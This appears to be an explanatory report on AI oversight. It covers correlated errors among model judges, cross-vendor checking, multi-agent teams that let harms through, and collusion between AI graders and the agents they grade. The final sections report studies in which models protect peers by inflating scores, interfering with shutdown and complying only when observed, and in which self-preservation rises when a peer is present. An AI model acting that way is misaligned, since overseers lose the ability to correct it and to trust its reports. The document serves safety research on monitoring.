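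They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The result weakens the hope that better models will make better independent checkers, though the tests were multiple-choice and newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested.

### How often models are wrong together

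*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. It used three datasets: 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face; 71 models answering 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard; and 20 models rating 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the Hugging Face data, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

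Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on HELM. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face data, the only dataset where it could be tested. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than the developer. In the study's regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often, roughly six times the effect of a shared developer. If a buyer picks the best model from each of two companies, having different developers reduces this agreement slightly, but the models' high accuracy increases it much more.

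More recent measurements show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferred answers, the three models averaged 92% accuracy, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the joint miss formula, two judges that each err on 8% of cases would both err on about 4.8%, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

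They also estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth, using n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the mean correlation between their errors. The three judges here are worth 1.4 independent judges. This figure describes the information in an average vote, so it differs from Yang's conversion of a joint miss rate into a number of layers.

Errors in the answer key probably explain part of the correlation. When the key is wrong, all the judges who answer correctly are marked wrong on the same case. Suppose 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on another 4% of cases. The measured correlation would be about 0.46 even though the judges' real errors were uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random for a panel of ten weaker judges, and the correlation barely changed. But those judges erred on more than a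 third of the pairs, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation much less. The 0.56 is better read as an upper estimate of the correlation between the strongest judges' real errors.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide how two sentences relate, for example whether the first implies the second. By the same formula, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two related datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, so an organisation that treats unanimous verdicts as near-certain will be wrong in about one in eleven of those cases on similar material.

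Correlations between pairs can also understate the risk that every layer fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these cases may again be faulty answer keys, but an underestimate makes sense because a pairwise average hides the few problems that every model gets wrong.

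Human checkers are not fully independent of each other either, though they seem to be more independent than AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

It is less clear whether the newest models are converging further. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), agreement beyond chance rose from 0.06 for pairs of 2024 models to 0.18 for pairs from 2026. The 2026 group contained more of the strongest closed models, so the effects of age and capability can't be separated. The models' agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, so some of the convergence may be on good answers, which does no harm to oversight.

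### What a second vendor changes

The usual advice is to use a checker from a different vendor, and good evidence supports this when one model checks another's answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks. They measured *verifier gain*, which is how much accuracy improves when a system keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct.

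Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and the checker accepts 95% of its right answers. If the checker also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, 85% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 15 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain falls to less than 4 points. Lu and colleagues found that checkers from other model families produced the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled their own. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from self-checking, probably because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% and 73% of their outputs, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

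When models judge work that none of them produced, the vendor matters much less. Hossain and colleagues found a mean error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Chen found slightly higher correlations within a family than across families, at 0.53 and 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. These findings are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, because using a checker from a different vendor removes most of the leniency that models show towards their own reasoning but leaves most of the errors that strong models have in common.

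Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation much more. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download. But the weak models were right 66% of the time. The table applies these averages to 1,000 comparisons on which a first judge makes 80 errors.

| Second judge | Errors of the first judge that it disputes | Correct verdicts that it disputes | All disputes |
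|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (92% accurate, correlation 0.56) | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Small open-weight model (66% accurate, correlation 0.07) | 44 | 304 | 348 |

The weaker model disagrees with the strong judge on more of the judge's errors. But a person reviewing every disagreement would have to read 284 more cases to find 12 more errors. Majority voting avoids the extra reading, with mixed results. A panel of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the eleven-model panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

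Sending only disputed cases to a person also misses the shared errors, since nobody disputes them. A rule that escalates uncertain cases may not catch them either. In a small test on 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, their confidence tended to be high.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested mixing models from different vendors on a task closer to an approver's job. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and the 150 errors planted in them. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions together found 64 of the errors (43%), while one such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%).

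But the two reviewers in the mixed pair did not miss errors independently. They missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been unrelated. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught 52% of errors and the mixed pair caught 57%, so much of the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also chose one of the more favourable pairings of runs, and the catch rate of mixed pairs went as low as 45%. The same-model figures are hard to check because the original outputs of those reviews no longer exist.

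An outside reviewer also makes its own mistakes. Song attributes 9% of the outsiders' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge, and in most of these the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. A company whose agent uses a recent software library could expect regular false alarms of this kind from a reviewer with no knowledge of the library.

### When a strong relative beats a weaker outsider

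A second checker from a different model family can share fewer errors with the first and still be the worse choice. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of harmful actions. A strong second checker from the same family also misses 10% overall, but it misses half of those that got past the first, so 5% get past both. A checker from a different family, if its errors are fully independent of the first's, improves on that 5% as long as it misses fewer than half of all harmful actions. With a miss rate of 30%, 3% would get past both checkers, and with a miss rate of 60%, 6% would. It can therefore add more protection than the same-family checker even if it misses many more harmful actions on its own.

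However, full independence is the most favourable assumption for the outsider. Weak models often miss the same cases that strong ones find hard. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check difficult mathematical solutions step by step. Claude Sonnet 4 marked almost everything as correct and could not identify the errors of stronger models. Such a checker raises few false alarms but adds almost nothing. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini may miss its own mistakes partly because they are hard to find, and not only because they are its own.

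*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of the trade-off. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competitive programming problems, then reviewed both its own programs and the other model's. The reviewer could read the program but not run it, and had to return a final version. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

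| Writer | No review | Reviewed by itself | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |

Claude, the stronger programmer, was better than GPT-5.5 at correcting GPT-5.5's programs. It repaired 26 of the 33 failures, while GPT-5.5 repaired 21. GPT-5.5 did harm when it tried to correct Claude's programs. It was no worse than Claude at finding errors, and each model repaired 3 of the 10 failures, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 programs that had worked, while Claude broke 3.

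A reviewer can do this kind of damage only if it can rewrite the work. An approver that can only allow or block an action cannot break a program. Its equivalent mistake is to block something harmless, which causes delay and may send the case to a person. Xiang and colleagues also tested only one pair of models, on self-contained puzzles. Their results do show that self-review can be worth the money. It added $0.12 to the cost of each GPT-5.5 program, or about $0.95 for each additional program that passed, compared with about $1.40 for Claude's review.

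An organisation choosing a second checker therefore has to test each candidate on the cases the first one misses, which takes more data than an ordinary test. If the first checker misses 10% of harmful actions, collecting 100 of its misses requires about 1,000 harmful actions with reliable labels. The organisation also needs to run the candidates on harmless actions to count their false alarms. As the self-attribution experiments show, the actions should come from the agent the checker will supervise and reach the checker in the same format as in real use.

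## Teams of agents in which no one checks the whole

A team of agents can let through a harm that one of its members would have caught working alone. The cause seems to be how the team divides the work. Blind spots shared between copies of a model can't explain the difference, because the lone agent has them too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same model.

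### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 labelled patient records to work from. The researchers then tested the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

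The task set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, even if the program treats nobody else. A program within the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it catches at most half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

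The team's project manager read the task, divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coding agents. All nine shared a folder, but they could not message one another, and the manager could not edit files. This arrangement made no coder responsible for the finished program.

The safety score for this job is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches. The table shows how much lower the average safety score for this job and a second one, a news recommender, was in percentage points when a team did the work. The researchers typically ran each combination of model and arrangement about thirty times.

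| Model | Sepsis classifier | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict how a model will behave in a team from how it behaves alone, or even from how it behaves in a team on a different job.

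A higher safety score doesn't always mean a better decision. A program that treats everyone catches every case, but it costs $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as their standard because its choice shows how the model weighs the two goals when it sees the whole problem. The gap measures how far the team departs from that choice. The researchers picked goals that had to conflict, so the gap might be much smaller in a project where the safe design costs nothing extra.

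### The news recommender

The second job was to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, half of which were misinformation. The safety goal allowed at most 5% misinformation in the list, and the business goal was 5 million views. Misinformation drew more views in the data, so the two goals conflicted again. The business goal could not be met, because even the 50 most popular articles, 72% of which were misinformation, had only about 4.3 million views in total. A full list could not meet the safety goal either, because only 45 articles were genuine.

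Both jobs come from an earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams on these two software jobs and ten consulting assignments. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams on average scored higher on the business goals and lower on safety or ethics.

In one of the recommender runs, a team of agents worked against its own stated aim. One agent wrote documentation that listed minimising misinformation among the system's goals. Another wrote the ranking code, which placed articles higher the more they looked like misinformation. The mistake may have arisen because that formula would suit a queue for fact-checkers. In the resulting list, 88% of the articles were misinformation, compared with 20% in the list produced by a single agent, whose code penalised misinformation.

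The consulting assignments were based on real enforcement cases by US federal agencies. In one, a bank wants more profit from consumer loans and mentions that lower-income households and some minority communities bring in the most revenue. A single agent refused to target these groups and proposed an alternative, while a team of agents wrote a plan to concentrate on poorer postal districts. Some agents on the team had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding paperwork to the plan to defend the bank against regulators. In other runs, agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected and then stopped including those colleagues.

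Single agents refused more often than teams, but refusals explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also found the teams' work less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. When Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the consulting assignments with newer models, they found a clear gap for Opus 4.1, some gap for Opus 4.7 and smaller gaps for the other models.

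### Testing, discovering and fixing

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility. A harmful program can get through a team in two ways. The agents may never run the complete program on real data, so none of them sees it fail, or an agent may see it fail and leave the problem to someone else.

To measure this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript. For each run, it recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had discovered that it was failing patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. It also noted when an agent said that a colleague should fix the problem or that it didn't need fixing. It had to support each positive label with a quotation from the transcript.

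Mythos Preview teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they discovered it. The difference is larger than it may look, because any of a team's nine agents could have run the program, and one run would have counted. The behaviour is reasonable from each coder's point of view, because developers train agents to keep to their instructions, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' code uninvited is dangerous in a different way.

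The researchers then used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups disappears when we compare members that behaved alike. Suppose sepsis programs score 80 when some agent attempts a fix and 40 when none does, whether a single agent or a team built them. If single agents attempt a fix in 80% of their runs and teams in 20%, their average scores will be 72 and 48. This 24-point gap comes entirely from how often they attempt a fix, so it disappears when we compare only runs with an attempted fix, or only runs without one.

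The real data, from 1,054 runs, are less tidy, so the researchers used a regression to make the same kind of comparison:

- Allowing only for the model, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams.
- Between runs that were also alike in whether anyone tested the program, the gap was 18.4 points.
- Between runs alike in testing and discovery, it was 16.8 points.
- Between runs alike in all three behaviours, it was 3.9 points, which could easily be chance.

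The three behaviours therefore account for 20.2 of the 24.1 points, or 84%. The 20.2-point estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 30. Most of the reduction comes with the last step. Discovering the harm without fixing it did not help. Among runs with the same testing and fixing, those in which an agent had seen the harm scored 17.6 points lower, presumably because agents see failures mainly in bad programs.

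The researchers assigned the jobs to teams or single agents at random, so we can be fairly confident that the arrangement caused the gap. They didn't assign testing or fixing at random, so something else, such as a more cautious start to a run, could have led to both more testing and a safer program. The labels could also be biased, because the annotator knew each program's final score before it read the transcripts. That may have made it more likely to conclude that a fix was missing in the bad runs. The annotator is also a Claude model reading the work of other Claude models.

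For the news recommender, the same analysis attributes only 16% of the gap to the three behaviours, an estimate that falls just short of statistical significance. Agents in teams discovered the harm in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% for sepsis, so they rarely had the chance to fix or ignore it. No agent in Mythos Preview's ordinary teams discovered it in any run.

Most of the recommender gap must have another cause, and the earlier study suggests one. Shen and colleagues found that single agents usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a rule against headlines in capital letters, while teams mostly relied on the language model alone. A design choice like this lowers the safety score before anyone has had a failure to discover. That choice may still come from dividing the work, since a coder who receives only the ranking module may not think of safeguards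 as part of it.

### Bystanders

The term "diffusion of responsibility" comes from research on emergencies. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students talk over an intercom, each alone in a room, until one of the other speakers, who was actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% reported the seizure before the voice cut out. When they thought one other person was listening, 62% did, and with four others, 31%. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. By the time the voice cut out, four extra bystanders had added nothing to the victim's chances of getting help, and in the first minute they made help less likely. The students who failed to report were not indifferent, and many had trembling hands.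 Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided, because the duty to act and the blame for not acting seemed to be spread over everyone present. An AI agent presumably doesn't fear blame or embarrassment. The cases also differ because every student heard the seizure, while most of the sepsis teams never saw their program fail.

### A reviewer and a safety lead

Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review each other's work did not reliably bring teams back to the single agent's level. They tried eight dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. No coder could finish a module until the reviewer approved it. Telling reviewers to consider how the module would affect the safety of the whole system, and to request changes if they had concerns, did not reliably restore that level either.

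Four other changes did better on average. A *group chat* let all nine agents talk to one another. A *safety document*, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, set out what the finished system had to achieve. A *designated safety lead*, whom the manager chose from the eight coders, was responsible for the safety of the complete program and could change any file. The fourth change combined the lead with the document. The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points.

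| Arrangement | Sepsis classifier | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The effects behind these averages varied a lot by model and task. The group chat closed nearly all of Mythos Preview's gap on the sepsis job, but it did not help Sonnet 4.6 and made Opus 4.6 slightly worse. The safety lead worked well for sepsis but hardly at all for the recommender, where it lowered Opus 4.1's score. The combination was the most dependable, though it closed only about a third of the recommender gap with Opus 4.6.

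The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. Teams with a lead tested the whole program more and fixed more of what they found. These behaviours account for 76% of the lead's benefit on the sepsis job, but 6% of the document's. The document probably made each coder more cautious within its own module, which may also be why teams with both remedies scored higher on sepsis than single agents did. The extra caution has a drawback, because a program usually catches more cases by treating more patients.

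A safety lead can catch failures that a safety reviewer misses because it has to keep working until the complete program is safe, which means running the program and dealing with whatever it finds. A reviewer gives a verdict on work that someone else submits, and its task ends once it approves. Suppose a team of agents writes the online shop's program for deleting unused accounts. One module selects the accounts, mistakenly including those of active customers, and another deletes them. An agent reviewing the second module could correctly report that it deletes exactly the accounts it receives. A safety lead that ran the whole program on a copy of the database would see the active customers' accounts disappear.

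The lead seems to have worked because a single agent had both the duty to check the whole system and the power to change it. Two other remedies didn't give both to a single agent, and neither closed the gap on the sepsis job. In one, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, whichever module it came from, so eight coders had the same duty as the lead. In the other, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do. This put one agent in charge, but the manager couldn't edit the code and depended on coders to notice problems. The instructions differed in other ways too, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

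Shen and colleagues' software teams had peer approval from the start, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve. In one run, an agent devised a method for choosing articles that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of the ranking engine to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer may even make things worse, because the author checks its own work less carefully.

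People also behave differently when they are put in charge. In *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, Moriarty (1975) staged thefts of a radio from a beach blanket. Sunbathers who had agreed to watch the owner's things were more likely to notice the theft and, if they noticed it, more likely to stop the thief. The sepsis teams failed at these same two steps, discovery and action.

In the consulting assignments, the equivalent of the safety lead was an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation, with authority over the whole team. With Opus 4.1, adding this agent raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent.

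A safety lead agent that runs on the same model as the coding agents is likely to share their blind spots. A person or a company still has to answer for what the team produces.

### Other models and other teams

All the teams in *Aligning AI Teams* ran on Claude models. Shen and colleagues had tried two OpenAI models and found no general gap, but neither result is very informative, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send their emails in the right format. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on the consulting and sepsis jobs, but not on the recommender. Anthropic's next two Opus models had gaps of about 35 points on sepsis in the later study, which used a different team. So better training of individual models has not reliably solved the problem.

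Newer models from both companies behaved similarly in another kind of team. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each of several researchers an agent and had the agents share a computing budget too small for all the researchers' jobs. As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer Sonnet 5 agents therefore acted in a team of sixteen than in a team of four. The agents served different people, so their inaction may partly have been reluctance to interfere with someone else's work.

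Here too, adding a lead improved the results of the Claude teams at every size, even when the lead could only advise. In a related task, four agents each tried to get a software fix into a release before a deadline. Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead as with one, once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority. A ranking settles most of the choices in that task, but a safety document for a sepsis program also requires some agent to run the program and count the patients it misses.

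## Supervising agents that protect the agents they supervise

A grading agent with a *shared blind spot* passes bad work because it doesn't detect the faults. A grader that is *lenient towards its own kind* detects a fault but judges it too mildly when the work comes from a similar model. A *colluding* grader recognizes that the work should fail but passes it because it is cooperating with the agent that produced it. The owner receives the same passing grade in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. A different model might not have the blind spot, and hiding who did the work might reduce the leniency. A colluding grader already recognizes the bad work, so the owner has to change its incentives for misreporting or which agents it grades.

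### Cooperation that nobody wanted

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. The teams that built the sepsis classifier come closest to this. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where they shouldn't.

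Collusion between people or firms usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, such as price-fixing. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly for AI systems. It may make little sense to say that a simple trading program intends anything, and two programs can coordinate without exchanging recognisable messages. Agents that have no temptation to compete, because their aims already coincide, can also collude against the person who deployed them.

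Collusion can arise with little intention. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 onwards, and adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The algorithms probably learned to keep prices high, without anyone needing to program them to collude.

Many methods for supervising AI rely on the checker not cooperating with the system it checks. But matching decisions are weak evidence of cooperation, because they can also have a common cause. For example, two copies of a model that approve the same harmful command look coordinated even if they have had no contact.

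If a grading agent passes the work of the agent that deleted the online shop's active accounts, the owner can find out more by repeating the grading with one thing changed.

| Change | Shared blind spot | Leniency towards its own kind | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated model did the same work | Still passes it | Fails it | Fails it, if the grader has no arrangement with that model |
| The grade has no consequences for the other agent | Still passes it | Still passes it | Fails it |
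| The grader writes out its reasoning | Doesn't mention the fault | Plays the fault down | May note the fault, then leave it out of the report |

Reading the grader's written reasoning is the weakest of these tests, since the reasoning may not match the process that produced the grade. Removing the consequences is a better test of honesty, because a fault is equally easy to see whether or not the grade has consequences. If a grader passes 10% of failing agents when the grade has no consequences and 35% when a fail means shutdown, blind spots and ordinary leniency can explain the 10%, but not the other 25 percentage points. Self-attribution bias counts as leniency, because it depended on who had produced the action.

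Even a large difference would prove only that the grader protects the other agent. It would not prove that the two agents are colluding, because the one that benefits may have offered nothing in return.

### The foreman and his workers

Economists usually explain a supervisor's dishonesty by what someone gives him for it. Later work builds on the model in Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published as an article in 1986). In this model, a *principal* wants work done, an *agent* does it, and a *supervisor*, who sees more of the work than the principal can, reports on it. For example, the principal could be a manager, the agent a worker and the supervisor a foreman.

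In Tirole's main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the principal sees only that the parts arrive. A production engineer inspects a sample but can always report fewer faults than he found. If the principal can observe every payment between the people involved, she can easily solve this by paying the engineer a fixed wage whatever he reports, so he has no reason to lie, and paying the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. The information costs her only the engineer's wage.

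Secret payments ruin this arrangement. Each reported fault costs the worker money, so he and the engineer do better if the engineer reports none and they share what the worker saves. A principal who expects this learns nothing from the reports, so she is better off without an engineer. Tirole thinks a supervisor can still be useful if the principal also observes something related to the true quality, because she can then make the engineer's pay depend on it.

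Few of these rewards are in money, which would be evidence of the deal. Workers can reward a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining. A defence contractor can hire the civil servant who oversaw it and say it wanted his talents. Tirole also cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French public organisations mostly sided with their employees. Crozier described many cases in which a controller had good reasons to falsify information so that the group he monitored would reach satisfactory results.

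Foremen who cover for workers do more harm than the visible cases suggest, because organisations that expect this stop asking foremen for information. Tirole thinks this is one reason large organisations rely on impersonal rules. An employee who only applies a rule has no discretion to exchange for money or favours.

### What silence costs

Suppose an agent would lose 100 if the supervisor exposed a fault. The agent will pay up to 100 for silence, so the principal has to reward an honest report with at least 100. If the principal offers only 70, the agent can pay the supervisor 85, which leaves each of them 15 better off than if the supervisor had reported the fault.

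A favour may be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the agent. If L is the agent's loss and k is the share of a payment's value that reaches the supervisor, the reward R for an honest report has to satisfy:

R ≥ k·L

For cash, k, the share of a bribe's value that reaches the supervisor, is close to 1. If an agent that would lose 100 can offer only favours, and 40% of their value reaches the supervisor, a reward of 40 is enough to get the supervisor to report the agent. A principal can therefore save money by making favours harder to exchange. Harsher penalties raise the reward needed, because an agent that would lose 200 will offer twice as much for silence.

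The principal can also check some of the work herself. If she rechecks one case in five and always finds the fault, the supervisor's silence saves the agent only 80 on average. If the supervisor would lose a job worth 300 to him when caught, he loses 60 on average by staying silent. Even if the agent can pay him in cash, a reward of just over 20 then makes honesty the better choice for him.

A supervisor who earns 100 for every fault he reports has a reason to invent faults, unless the principal demands evidence that he can't forge. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a case in which the agent pays the supervisor beforehand not to monitor, so the supervisor has no findings to suppress.

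### A supervisor without an income

An AI grader has no bank account and no job to lose. Its income is fixed at zero, so under Tirole's model it should report honestly, like an engineer on a fixed wage whom nobody can pay in secret. This resistance to bribery is a serious argument for AI supervisors.

Other parts of the model apply to AI supervisors with little change. The grader sees work that the owner doesn't, and the owner acts on the grader's report. Tirole argues that secret bargains last because the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly, and agents that remember past work could have such a relationship.

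The assumption that the supervisor cares only about income is the least likely to hold. Tirole departs from it when he discusses real organisations, where workers and foremen also exchange affection and respect. A language model has learned from human writing, including writing about loyalty between colleagues, and might show similar loyalty to the agents it supervises without receiving anything in return.

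The closest thing an AI grader has to a wage is the reward signal in training, a score that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. Unlike a payment for each honest report, this score comes before the grader starts work and covers only a limited set of practice cases. It encourages honesty only if the developer can tell which reports are honest.

### Eight models grade a colleague

Potter, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether eight models protect one another without being asked or rewarded for it, a behaviour they call *peer-preservation*. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, GPT 5.2 from OpenAI, and DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7 from Chinese companies. Several now have successors.

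Each model worked as a *critic agent* at a fictional company called OpenBrain. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication by another group, describes the tasks. In one, the critic scored 20 of another agent's outputs against a benchmark, and the company would retire that agent if the score fell below a threshold. The researchers had chosen outputs that should fail. In another, the critic summarised a year of financial data for the other agent and gave a grade from A to C. The data showed steady losses, which called for a C under the company's guidelines, and an agent graded C would be shut down.

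The instructions didn't ask the critic to protect anyone. The critic learned about its past work with the other agent from a company file, from the file and its instructions together, or from a summary in its memory. The researchers varied this history and gave the other agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. An honest critic would fail the agent in all three cases, so any difference between the cases shows the effect of the relationship. The researchers also subtracted a baseline from the score inflation rates, which should keep ordinary marking errors from counting as protection.

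All eight models protected other agents in some way. Their behaviours included inflating scores, interfering with the shutdown process, complying only when observed and moving the other model's files out of danger. Models protected even agents they recognised as uncooperative, but they did more for cooperative ones.

The 99% figure is a rate of shutdown interference, not score inflation. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a rate of 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash when the peer facing shutdown was a trusted one. Neither the article nor the study's abstract gives score inflation rates for each model, so a company can't use the 99% figure to tell how often GPT 5.2 would pass a failing agent.

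The models' reasoning shows that, in at least some runs, they inflated scores knowingly rather than by overlooking errors. The researchers gave them a scratch pad and told them that nobody would monitor it. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, reasoning that this would lift the other agent above the threshold. To aim for the threshold, it needed some idea of the true score. The replication examined Kimi K2.5's reasoning in a different task. In 99% of the runs where the model misbehaved, it recognised the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead.

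An owner who can't see the reasoning could look for a similar pattern in the grades. For example, if the pass mark is 12 out of 20 and a grader gives many 12s and 13s but hardly any 10s or 11s, the consequences of a failing grade are probably influencing its scores.

Having a peer also made some models more likely to interfere with their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 31% of runs with a peer and 1% without one. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, by Rundong Yang, reports the same pattern in a separate experiment, where self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. An agent that grades itself may therefore become less reliable when it joins a team.

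### Is the effect real?

The most obvious objection is that the scenarios were contrived. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 found that, in earlier experiments, models schemed to avoid their own shutdown largely because their prompts stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without that language the scheming almost disappeared, and companies hardly ever write such prompts. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts didn't contain such language. The team also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in two tools that companies use to build agents, and the model still frequently protected its peer.

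This reply answers DeepMind's criticism, but the scenarios still give the critic strong cues. A trusted partner, a failing score and a shutdown threshold together suggest a story about loyalty, whereas a real grading system might mention neither the relationship nor the shutdown. The tests in commercial tools used a file-handling task, so they don't show how models grade in those tools. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents have helped one another through an unsanctioned message board, but this is evidence about agents working side by side, not about graders.

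The researchers accept that the behaviour may instead be role-play. Their other possible explanations are patterns copied from training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. The group's newsletter, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), describes peer-preservation as a label for observed behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness or intent. Dawn Song argues that the practical implications are the same whatever the mechanism.

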